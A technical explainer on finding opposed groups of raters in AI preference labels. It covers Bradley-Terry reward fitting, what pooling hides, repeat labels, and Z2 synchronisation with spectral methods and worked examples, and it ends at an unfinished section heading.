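# Finding opposed rater groups in preference labels: Z2 synchronisation, spectral and belief-propagation estimators, and their noise thresholds

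## Preference labels, reward models and rater blocs

Preference labels record which of two AI responses a person liked better. Companies that build chatbots collect them from paid raters and use them to steer later training, usually after pooling all the raters' choices. If the raters fall into two camps that disagree in a regular way, pooling hides this. The individual choices are sometimes enough to identify the camps, without asking anyone about politics, religion or background, because people in the same camp agree unusually often. Mathematicians call the core of this task Z2 synchronisation, which means recovering a list of +1s and −1s from noisy measurements of the products of its entries. For large groups there is a sharp noise threshold, below which fairly simple methods find the camps and above which no method does better than guessing.

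### From a choice to a reward

In a comparison, raters choose between two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. The first response, from the older model Flan-T5-XXL, is "Jacob Zuma". The second, from GPT-4, is that Cyril Ramaphosa is president, with a note that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second response.

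A signed label records such a choice as +1 if the rater chose the first response and −1 if the rater chose the second. The South African example gives −1. The label is 0 if the rater did not see the comparison, and 0 is never used for a tie. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, but swapping them flips every rater's label on that comparison and so does not change who agreed with whom.

Developers usually use preference labels to train a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks this into four steps. First, raters compare or rank responses. If several people judged the same responses, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. They then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring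 responses more likely. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number.

To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater chooses A as

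P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, and 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change the probability, so labels can determine only the differences in reward between responses, as Liu and colleagues point out. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula and pooled choices.

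Developers still train leading models on human labels of this kind in 2026, alongside much cheaper substitutes. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) includes human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic also uses AI feedback. In a January 2026 post on Claude's new constitution, a statement of the values it wants its models to have, it explains that Claude uses the document to rank possible responses, and that these rankings can train later models. Other developers write scoring criteria, or rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds these in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though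 they are only partly documented. Some projects buy no new labels. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, takes its scores from a reward model that another group had already released. Price is one reason to use these substitutes. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. For training a model to be helpful, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data did better only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models they tried. For summaries, human data never overtook synthetic data. Those models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

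### What pooling does to a split

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B. Fifty belong to a group whose members choose A with probability 0.9, and the other fifty belong to a group whose members choose A with probability 0.1. On average, 45 people from the first group and 5 from the second choose A, for a total of 50 out of 100.

The fitted reward follows directly. Let p be the pooled share of choices for A and d the reward difference r(A) − r(B). Training minimises the average penalty

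−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)),

where σ is the logistic function. The slope of this expression is σ(d) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(d) = p, that is, at d = log(p / (1 − p)). With p = 0.5 the difference is exactly 0, and the reward model scores A and B alike. Fitted to either group alone, it would have found a difference of +2.2 or −2.2. A hundred people choosing by coin toss would also have produced a difference of 0, and there are proofs that pooled labels cannot separate these cases.

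According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the last step of training would ideally multiply the chatbot's old probability for each response by e^(βr) and rescale the results, where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly rewards affect the probabilities. With β = 1, the first group's reward would multiply the odds of A over B by nine, and the second group's would divide them by nine. The difference of 0 in the pooled reward leaves the odds unchanged. So on the questions that divide the raters most evenly, the chatbot keeps the tendency it had before this step.

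If the groups are unequal, with the first making up 60% of the pool, the share choosing A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the fitted difference is 0.32. This is a weak preference for A that matches neither group's. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting a model. With enough raters per comparison, A then wins the vote, and the resulting labels don't reflect the preference of the other 40% of the pool at all.

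With three responses, the pooled reward can favour one that neither group likes best. Suppose one group's favourite is A and the other's is B, and each group picks a bland response C over its own favourite 40% of the time and over the other group's favourite 80% of the time. Pooled, C beats both A and B with probability 0.6, so it gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited data and freedom to assign any reward, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does. This eighteenth-century voting method scores each option by its average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. The Borda rule has defenders because it tends to pick compromises that no group strongly rejects, but developers who fit a reward model this way may be using it without intending to.

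Whether any of this is a fault depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. If raters merely stand in for the designers, who lack time to judge every case, then disagreement is error and averaging it away is sensible. If raters are evidence of what a community thinks, the split is part of what the designers are trying to measure. If raters have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, then fairness to the minority also matters. Coyne argues that in the second and third cases, when a majority and a minority have very different preferences, the designers may have reason to weight labels by group. To do that, they need to know that the groups exist and who is in them.

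### What counts as a bloc

A bloc, in what follows, is one of two groups of raters whose preferences differ systematically over many comparisons. Rater i's bloc is x_i, which is +1 or −1; which bloc gets which sign is a matter of convention. On comparison number k, the expected label of rater i is

a_k + x_i b_k.

The shared lean a_k is the part of the average label that both blocs have in common, and the bloc contrast b_k is the part that has opposite signs in the two blocs. In the pooling example, one bloc's average label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the other's is −0.8, so the shared lean is 0 and the contrast is 0.8. A factual question such as the one about the South African president would probably have a strong shared lean and hardly any contrast.

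A careless rater who clicks at random produces labels that average 0 on every comparison, and agrees with each other rater half the time on the contested comparison above. Two attentive members of the same bloc agree on it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and members of opposite blocs with probability 0.18. Some disagreement is normal even among attentive people. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee and colleagues report that two of them labelled the same 50 comparisons per task under the same instructions, and agreed on 80% of those about helpfulness and 60% of those about summaries. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many raters' answers represent no genuine preference at all. A milder concern is that a rater may find both responses good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three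 responses separately, with three people to a prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two responses each had majority approval. If the same people had been forced to choose between two acceptable responses, their +1s and −1s would have meant little.

A bloc also differs from a demographic group. A developer can ask raters about their age or ethnicity in advance, but a bloc shows up only in the labels, and the two may overlap only loosely. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% favoured the privileges, so guessing a Malay respondent's view from ethnicity would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. This was also only one question, which is not enough to establish a bloc.

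That leaves personal taste. A rater who detests bulleted lists will mark them down every time, so they are more predictable than a careless rater. But if nobody else shares the aversion, it affects only that rater's labels and creates no pattern of agreement among the other raters. A bloc requires many raters who lean the same way on the same comparisons.

### The table of labels and its eigenvectors

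These distinctions all concern which raters agree with each other, so the data must record each rater's labels separately. The natural format is a table with one row per rater and one column per comparison, as in this very small example.

| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Comparison 4 | Comparison 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rater 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
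| Rater 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rater 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Real tables are far emptier. In the training data of *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a collection of human judgments on how AI agents handle private information, each prompt has between 2 and 6 raters, with a mean of 2.47. If 300 people had done the rating, their labels would fill less than 1% of the table. A comparison with six raters gives 15 pairs of raters to check against each other, one with two raters gives one pair, and one with a single rater gives none.

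The agreement matrix records, for each pair of raters in the table, the number of times they agreed minus the number of times they disagreed. Raters 1 and 2 agree on all three comparisons they share, which gives +3, and so do raters 3 and 4. Rater 3 disagrees with raters 1 and 2 every time, which gives −3 for each pair. Rater 4 disagrees with raters 1 and 2 twice each and agrees with both on comparison 5, which gives −1 for each pair.

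An eigenvector of this matrix is easiest to understand as the result of a repeated calculation. Rater 1 starts with a score of 1 and everyone else with 0. In each round, a rater's new score is the sum of the other raters' scores, each multiplied by the agreement between the two raters. The first round gives 0, 3, −3 and −1. The second gives 19, 10, −12 and −12, and the signs already separate raters 1 and 2 from raters 3 and 4. After more rounds the scores settle into fixed proportions, about 1, 1, −1.15 and −0.76, and each further round multiplies all of them by about 7.2. A list of scores is an eigenvector if a round multiplies every score by the same number, and that number is its eigenvalue. A matrix for n raters has n eigenvectors, and the repeated calculation converges to the one whose eigenvalue is largest in size.

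Everyone who saw comparison 5 chose the first response. If most comparisons were like that, every pair of raters would agree, all the settled scores would have the same sign, and the blocs would not show. Anyone looking for blocs therefore has to remove the shared preference from the labels first.

Noise is the other difficulty. If every rater chose labels by coin toss, the eigenvalues of a large agreement matrix, with the shared lean removed, would fall in a band with a fairly definite upper edge. If two blocs differ only very slightly, the eigenvalues look much the same, and the eigenvector of the largest one sorts raters no better than chance. As the blocs' preferences move further apart, one eigenvalue eventually rises above the band and becomes an outlier. Its eigenvector then partly matches the true blocs, and the match improves as the outlier moves further from the band. The point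 of separation is the noise threshold. The signal strength, λ, measures the size of the bloc pattern relative to the noise, scaled so that the threshold is at 1. With a few dozen raters the change is gradual, and it sharpens as the number of raters grows.

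## Telling a bloc from random disagreement

Suppose a developer shows responses A and B to many people, and half of them choose A. At least three different populations would give this result. In a torn population, everyone sees something to like in both responses and would choose A about half the time. In a split population, half firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. In an indifferent population, nobody has a preference, but the form offers only two buttons, so people press one at random.

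Averaging suits people who are torn, because their disagreement is noise, but it doesn't suit people who are split. If people are indifferent, the developer should change the question or add a third button. But Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that nobody can tell from the pooled choices alone which of these populations produced them.

### What anonymous labels leave open

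The proof uses three numbers for each comparison. Two of them depend on m_i, the average signed label rater i would give if asked about the comparison many times with no memory of earlier answers. This average is 1 for a rater who always chooses the first response and 0 for one who is torn or indifferent. The aggregate preference, μ, is the average of m_i over all raters. The persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m_i across raters. The non-binary mass, α, is the share of answers in which the rater would have picked neither response if allowed, because of a tie, a refusal to judge or indecision.

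All three populations have μ = 0. The torn one also has τ = 0 and α = 0, the split one has τ = 1 and α = 0, and the indifferent one has τ = 0 and α = 1. When the raters form two blocs of equal size, m_i is a_k + x_i b_k, so μ is the shared lean a_k and τ is the square of the bloc contrast b_k. The 0.9 and 0.1 blocs in the pooling example have a contrast of 0.8, so τ is 0.64.

Anonymous labels are a pile of +1s and −1s with no record of who gave which. Each one has probability (1 + μ)/2 of being +1. This expression contains neither τ nor α, so the pile determines μ and leaves the other two open within certain limits. A rater who has no preference in a fraction a_i of answers can have an m_i of at most 1 − a_i in size, and averaging this over raters gives α ≤ 1 − |μ|. Since m_i lies between −1 and 1, its square is never larger than its size. The average of m_i squared, which equals μ² + τ,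 is therefore at most 1 − α, and so

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Saravanan and colleagues show that every combination within these limits can occur. Suppose 70% of labels favour A, so that μ = 0.4. If everyone chooses A with probability 0.7, then τ = 0. If 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, then τ = 0.84. If 40% firmly prefer A and the rest have no preference, each choosing A or B with equal probability, then τ = 0.24 and α = 0.6.

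Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because torn and split populations produce the same distribution of labels. A test that reports a split in 10% of torn populations will therefore miss 90% of the split ones. The proof also assumes that people without a preference choose evenly, which favours anonymous labels. If those people tend to press the left-hand button, the estimate of μ is wrong too.

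### Asking the same rater twice

Split populations become visible when some raters label the same comparison twice. The product of two signed labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the probability of disagreement is one half of (1 − the average product). For labels from two raters drawn at random, the average product is μ², which gives

D_diff = (1 − μ²) / 2.

For two labels from the same rater, the average product is m_i squared, and over all raters this averages μ² + τ. So

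D_same = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2.

Subtracting one from the other leaves τ/2, and therefore

τ = 2 (D_diff − D_same).

In other words, persistent disagreement is twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater, asked twice, gives different answers. With the 0.9 and 0.1 blocs, two random raters disagree half the time, and one rater asked twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Persistent disagreement is therefore 2 × (0.5 − 0.18) = 0.64, as before.

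| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | τ from the formula | Share pressing a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Split | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

A "no preference" button separates indifferent people from torn ones, because the share of people who press it is α, but the button alone does not separate torn people from split ones. Repeats do not separate torn people from indifferent ones, so a developer who wants to distinguish all three groups needs both the button and repeats.

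The formula also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's leanings. Memory breaks this assumption. If people in a torn population repeated their earlier answer half the time and answered afresh otherwise, D_same would fall to 25%, and the formula would give τ = 0.5 although the true value is 0. A longer gap between the two sessions would weaken memory, but it would also give people more time to change their minds.

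Estimating τ for a single comparison from repeats also takes many answers. If n raters each answer twice, the average product of their two answers has a standard error of up to 1/√n, so 100 raters leave a standard error of up to 0.1 on τ, even if μ is known exactly. Averaging over many comparisons requires far fewer repeats per comparison but estimates only the average τ.

Saravanan and colleagues checked their results on synthetic data generated from the same assumptions as the proofs, so the check tests the algebra but isn't evidence about human raters. They tried to sort comparisons into noise, persistent disagreement and lack of preference. With 512 anonymous labels per comparison, the sorting was near chance. Adding up to 64 pairs of repeats identified the persistent disagreement, and adding up to 64 answers with a "no preference" option identified the lack of preference. Sorting all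 three reliably required both additions.

### Linked labels and three-way choices

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar limit by a different argument. It assumes several types of rater, each with its own reward function. A developer who wants to rank responses by their average reward over all raters cannot do so from anonymous labels alone, because the share of people who choose A does not measure how strongly each person feels. Suppose the share is 55%. If everyone has the same reward function, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A's reward ahead by 0.2. But the share is also 55% if 60% of people choose A with probability 0.91 and 40% choose it with probability 0.01. In that case B's average reward is ahead by 0.45, because the minority feels much more strongly.

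Shirali and colleagues also prove a limit on estimating how much reward differences vary between types. With anonymous labels, no method that minimises an average loss over the data, as most machine learning does, is guaranteed to approach the true variance as the data grow. They get round this by collecting pairs of labels from the same person, which may concern two different comparisons. They train a model on these pairs to predict how likely one person is to prefer the second response both times, then give it the same comparison twice instead of collecting repeat labels. If p_i is rater i's probability of choosing a given response, the model's outputs give the variance of p_i, which is τ/4. This approach depends on the model generalising from pairs of different comparisons to pairs of identical ones, which is its main weakness.

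Another option is to change the question raters answer. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as relevance or style. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, the pooled share is 50% on every comparison. If each person makes only one two-way choice, this population looks the same as one in which nobody cares about any of the features.

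The difference shows when people choose the best of three responses. Suppose the responses score −1, 0 and +1 on a single feature, and two equal groups weight it by +3 and −3. Each group mostly chooses its own extreme, so the middle response gets about 5% of the choices, compared with a third if nobody cared about the feature. Chidambaram and colleagues, drawing on a 2012 theorem from econometrics, state that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people. The conditions are that the responses vary enough, that raters' tastes are unrelated to which responses they see, and that extreme weights are not too common. The result concerns the mix of tastes in the population, and a developer would still have only a single answer from which to place any particular rater.

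In their simulation, three-way choices improved accuracy modestly for two of the three personalities. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. The algorithm alternates between guessing each user's personality and training one model per personality. With two-way choices, the best model for each of the opposite personalities predicted its preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy. With three-way choices, both figures rose to 58%, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained on plenty of data, with each user's true personality known, reached 76% and 77% on the opposite pair.

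Chidambaram and colleagues also point out that two-way choices are sufficient if each person makes enough of them on varied comparisons. They consider this impractical because the number of choices per person has to grow with the number of features in the reward function. But finding blocs is a smaller task than reconstructing every rater's reward function, since it only requires knowing who tends to side with whom.

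### From persistent disagreement to a bloc

Even τ = 1 on every comparison would not establish a bloc. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the values of μ, τ and α on one comparison do not constrain their values on any other. If each rater tossed a coin on first seeing a comparison and always gave that answer afterwards, every comparison would split the raters into two stable halves, but the halves would differ between comparisons. Two raters who agreed on one comparison would agree on the next only half the time. With two equal blocs and a contrast of 0.8 on both comparisons, they would agree on the next about 70% of the time.

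To see what each kind of data measures, add a personal term e_ik to the earlier formula, for rater i's own taste on comparison k:

m_ik = a_k + x_i b_k + e_ik.

We assume that the blocs are equal in size and that personal tastes are unrelated to bloc. Then τ on comparison k is b_k² plus the variance of e_ik, so repeats of the same comparison cannot separate the bloc split from personal taste. If a rater's personal terms on different comparisons are also unrelated, the covariance over all raters between their labels on two different comparisons, k and l (the average product minus the product of the averages), is b_k b_l, which reflects only the pattern that many raters share and not personal taste.

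That proviso can fail, because some tastes, such as a dislike of long answers, apply to many comparisons. If raters differ by degrees in how long they like answers to be, their labels will covary across comparisons even if most raters are near the middle and don't form two camps. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum and that their separate types are an approximation. Covariance across comparisons is therefore evidence of a shared dimension of taste, but a researcher still has to check whether raters cluster towards its two ends.

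To look for blocs, a researcher needs a rater identifier on each label, which can be a random code. Each rater must have labelled several comparisons, because a single label cannot show a repeated pattern, but no rater has to label the same comparison twice. Comparisons must also have labels from more than one rater, although a model that reads the text can partly avoid this requirement by treating similar comparisons alike. How many comparisons the raters must share depends on how strong the split is.

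### Why raters disagree in real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that come close to this design, and released the individual labels where the datasets' creators had published only combined ones. In MultiPref, 189 raters judged about 10,000 comparisons, with four raters per comparison, and could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 raters scored responses from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 comparisons, with three to five raters per comparison. The average rater labelled about 225 examples in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2. These totals imply that an average pair of raters shares about three comparisons in MultiPref and well under one in HelpSteer2.

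Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% and 15% respectively, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. These strong disagreements are hard to explain by indifference, particularly in MultiPref, where raters could have declared a tie.

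The researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new comparisons per dataset, with moderate agreement (0.68 and 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A comparison could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
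|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

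Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error. The table makes this plausible but does not prove it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the prompts and responses, without questioning the raters or asking them to label anything twice. When two responses differ in length, raters may disagree because some always want short answers and others always want long ones, or because a rater has no firm preference and might choose differently another day.

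The causes also differ in how likely they are to produce blocs. Ambiguous prompts are ambiguous in different ways, so raters who read one prompt alike may well disagree on the next. Errors divide raters who notice them from raters who don't, which could produce a lasting split between careful and careless raters. Length is the most common cause in both datasets and comes up in almost any comparison, so it is a strong candidate for a repeated pattern. Two blocs may therefore be raters who prefer long answers and raters who prefer short ones.

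A political or moral split would more likely show up in disagreements about safety and refusals. These are common in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, and rare in HelpSteer2. The same raters could therefore look divided on MultiPref's prompts but not on HelpSteer2's.

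## Turning preference labels into a Z2 synchronisation problem

A search for blocs can start from the labels alone, whether the raters are divided over length, layout, refusals or something else. Rater i's signed label on comparison k is y_ik, with expected value a_k + x_i b_k as before. In the simplest case, the raters have no shared lean (a_k = 0) and the contrast between blocs is equally strong on every comparison (b_k = ±ε). The sign of b_k determines which response each bloc favours, and it can change from one comparison to the next. With ε = 0.5, each rater picks the response their bloc favours with probability 0.75.

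### What a pair of raters reveals

Under the independent-noise assumption, each label's randomness is unrelated to every other label's, given the blocs and the comparison. The product y_ik y_jk, which is +1 if raters i and j agree on comparison k, then has a mean equal to the product of the two labels' means:

E[y_ik y_jk] = (x_i b_k)(x_j b_k) = ε² x_i x_j.

The sign of b_k cancels, so there is no need to know which bloc favours which response, or why. The result is positive for two members of the same bloc and negative for members of opposite blocs. Each shared comparison is therefore a noisy measurement of whether two raters belong to the same bloc. It is correct with probability (1 + ε²)/2, which is 62.5% for ε = 0.5 and 52% for ε = 0.2.

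If two raters share s comparisons, their average agreement has mean ε² x_i x_j and a standard deviation of about 1/√s. For ε = 0.2, they would have to share 625 comparisons for the noise to shrink to the size of the signal, but an average pair in MultiPref shares about three. A developer therefore can't tell from any one pair's comparisons whether the two raters belong to the same group or opposed groups, and has to combine weak evidence from thousands of pairs.

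The agreement matrix's entry for raters i and j is the sum of y_ik y_jk over all comparisons. The diagonal is uninformative because raters always agree with themselves. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) separates the diagonal from the rest of the matrix before looking for structure, and in small examples we can leave it blank.

### The Z2 problem and its origin

Z2 is the mathematical name for the group with two elements, here +1 and −1 under multiplication. For n raters, the signs to recover are the blocs x_1, …, x_n. In the textbook version, which Bandeira, Boumal and Voroninski (2016), in *On the low-rank approach for semidefinite programs*, set out, the reading for each pair is

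Y_ij = x_i x_j + σ W_ij,

where the W_ij are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the noise level. Dividing two raters' average agreement by ε² gives a reading of this form, with σ roughly equal to 1/(ε²√s). Another version has gaps, and each available reading is simply right or wrong. McRae, Abdalla and colleagues (2024), in *Nonconvex landscapes for Z2 synchronization and graph clustering are benign*, write the probability of a right reading as (1 + δ)/2. For two raters who share a single comparison, δ is ε².

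Z2 synchronisation grew out of the problem of recovering unknown angles from noisy measurements of the differences between them. *Angular Synchronization by Eigenvectors and Semidefinite Programming* (Singer, 2009) estimates the angles using the leading eigenvector of a matrix of measurements. If the only possible angles are 0 and 180 degrees, this is Z2 synchronisation. *Synchronization over Z2 and community detection in multiplex signed networks with constraints* (Cucuringu, 2015) describes an early use in locating sensors. A program works out the sensors' positions within small overlapping patches, but any patch may come out as its mirror image. Comparing overlapping patches shows whether they have the same orientation, and synchronisation then determines which ones to flip.

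Cucuringu also applied the method to votes in the US Senate from 1927 to 2009. He gave two senators in the same Congress a reading of +1 if they had voted alike on more than half of the bills, and −1 otherwise. He also put a +1 between the same senator's entries for any two Congresses. The leading eigenvector correctly identified 84% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats, counting each senator once per Congress. When he instead used the share of votes two senators had in common, a number between 0 and 1, none of the leading eigenvectors separated the parties. One reason is that 0 stood for senators who had never served together, while 0.01 would have meant almost total opposition. The agreement matrix avoids this problem because steady opposition gives a large negative number and 0 means no evidence either way.

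No method can tell from preference labels alone which bloc is which. *Decoding binary node labels from censored edge measurements* (Abbe, Bandeira and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a population of "reds" and "blues", where swapping everyone's colour leaves every reading unchanged. Similarly, changing the sign of every x_i and every b_k leaves a_k + x_i b_k unchanged, so collecting more labels does not help. To learn that one bloc likes long answers, someone has to read the responses it chose. The raters must also be connected through shared comparisons, directly or through other raters. Otherwise, the bloc names can be swapped separately in each unconnected set of raters, and the labels cannot be used to match blocs across sets.

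### Six raters and eight comparisons

Suppose raters 1, 2 and 3 belong to one bloc, raters 4, 5 and 6 belong to the other, and each rater labels eight comparisons.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rater 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Rater 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rater 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
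| Rater 5 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rater 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The first bloc favours the first response on comparisons 1, 3, 5 and 6 and the second response on the others, and the second bloc has the opposite preferences. In 11 of the 48 labels, a rater went against their own bloc's preference, close to the 12 expected with ε = 0.5. Comparison 7 is the only one on which every rater agreed with their own bloc.

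Raters 1 and 2 agree on five comparisons and disagree on three, so their entry in the agreement matrix is +2. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Rater 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | | +2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Rater 2 | +2 | | +2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | +2 | | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Rater 4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | | +2 | +2 |
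| Rater 5 | −2 | −4 | +2 | +2 | | 0 |
| Rater 6 | −6 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 | |

Of the 15 pairs, ten have the right sign, four are at 0, and one has the wrong sign because raters 3 and 5 come from different blocs but agree more often than not. Without noise, one could start from any rater and assign the others to blocs by following a chain of pairs, but here that can fail. Rater 2 mostly agrees with rater 3, who mostly agrees with rater 5, so the chain puts raters 2 and 5 in the same bloc, although they disagree on six of the eight comparisons.

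Using all the pairs at once is safer. A split's score is the sum of the entries for pairs it puts together minus the sum of the entries for pairs it separates. Under the textbook model, the split with the highest score is the most probable one. Six raters can be divided in 32 ways, counting the one that puts everybody in the same group. The true split has the highest score, 26. The second-best split scores 22 and moves rater 3, whose labels went against the bloc three times. With 200 raters there are about 8 × 10^59 splits to check, and Bandeira and colleagues note that no known efficient method works on every matrix.

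Power iteration, which finds the leading eigenvector by repeated matrix multiplication, gives the same answer here with far less work. The scores converge to about 1, 0.6 and 0.2 for the first bloc and −0.8, −0.6 and −0.8 for the second. Rater 3's placement is again the least certain, because the score of 0.2 is closest to zero.

### Removing the shared lean

Real comparisons have better and worse responses, so a_k is rarely 0. The expected product for two raters on comparison k is then

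(a_k + x_i b_k)(a_k + x_j b_k) = a_k² + a_k b_k (x_i + x_j) + b_k² x_i x_j.

Write A for the mean of a_k² over all comparisons and C for the mean of a_k b_k. B is the mean of b_k², the strength of the split. The average agreement between two raters becomes

A + C(x_i + x_j) + B x_i x_j.

Suppose that C is 0 and the blocs are equal in size. The average for a pair of raters is then A + B within a bloc and A − B between blocs. With A = 0.25 and B = 0.04, these averages are 0.29 and 0.21, so even raters in opposite blocs agree much more often than they disagree. The leading eigenvector gives all raters the same score, and the second separates the blocs. If B were larger than A, these two eigenvectors would swap places.

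If we add eight comparisons to the worked example, and all six raters choose the first response in each, every entry in the agreement matrix rises by 8. The lowest entry is then +2, so the leading eigenvector has only positive scores.

Subtracting each comparison's mean label from its labels fixes this. A unanimous comparison has a mean of +1, so all its labels become 0 and it no longer affects the scores. In the worked example, the true split then has the highest score again. With equal blocs and many raters, the mean label on comparison k is close to a_k, so subtracting it leaves rater i with an expected label of approximately x_i b_k, as in the simplest case.

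McRae and colleagues describe the same difficulty in finding two communities in a network from its links. A pattern common to everybody dominates the table of links, and they remove it by subtracting the overall average from every entry. Subtracting a single number from the agreement matrix is riskier for preference labels, because it removes A but not the term with C.

C differs from 0 when shared lean and bloc contrast are correlated. Suppose one bloc's expected label is +0.8 or −0.8 in each comparison, and the other's is +0.2 or −0.2 with the same sign. The average agreement is 0.64 within the first bloc, 0.04 within the second and 0.16 between them. These averages are all products of 0.8 and 0.2 with themselves or each other, so one eigenvector accounts for them and the second contains only noise. Subtracting each comparison's mean separates the blocs, leaving +0.3 or −0.3 for the first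 and the opposite for the second. But the two blocs prefer the same response in every comparison, and one may simply be less attentive. A developer who finds two blocs therefore has to check whether their average labels point in opposite directions before the mean is subtracted.

Unequal blocs cause a different problem. If 80% of raters have x_i = +1, the average of x_i is 0.6, and the mean label on comparison k is a_k + 0.6 b_k. Subtracting this mean leaves 0.4 b_k for the majority and −1.6 b_k for the minority. The signs still differ, but the majority's value is now close to 0, where noise can easily flip its sign. The strength of the split also falls, from B to 0.64 B, and with a 95% majority it would fall to 0.19 B.

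Subtracting the mean also works badly when each comparison has few labels. If two raters agree, their mean equals their common label, and both labels become 0. If they disagree, the mean is 0 and the product of their labels stays at −1. With two labels per comparison, only the disagreements therefore count. Agreements are ambiguous because both raters may just be recognising the better response. One could instead estimate the mean from a pooled reward model, which already predicts it from the text. A reward difference of d corresponds to a mean label of 2σ(d) − 1, where σ is the logistic function. Any error in the reward model's estimate would remain in every rater's labels as a shared lean.

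### The same model for crowd workers

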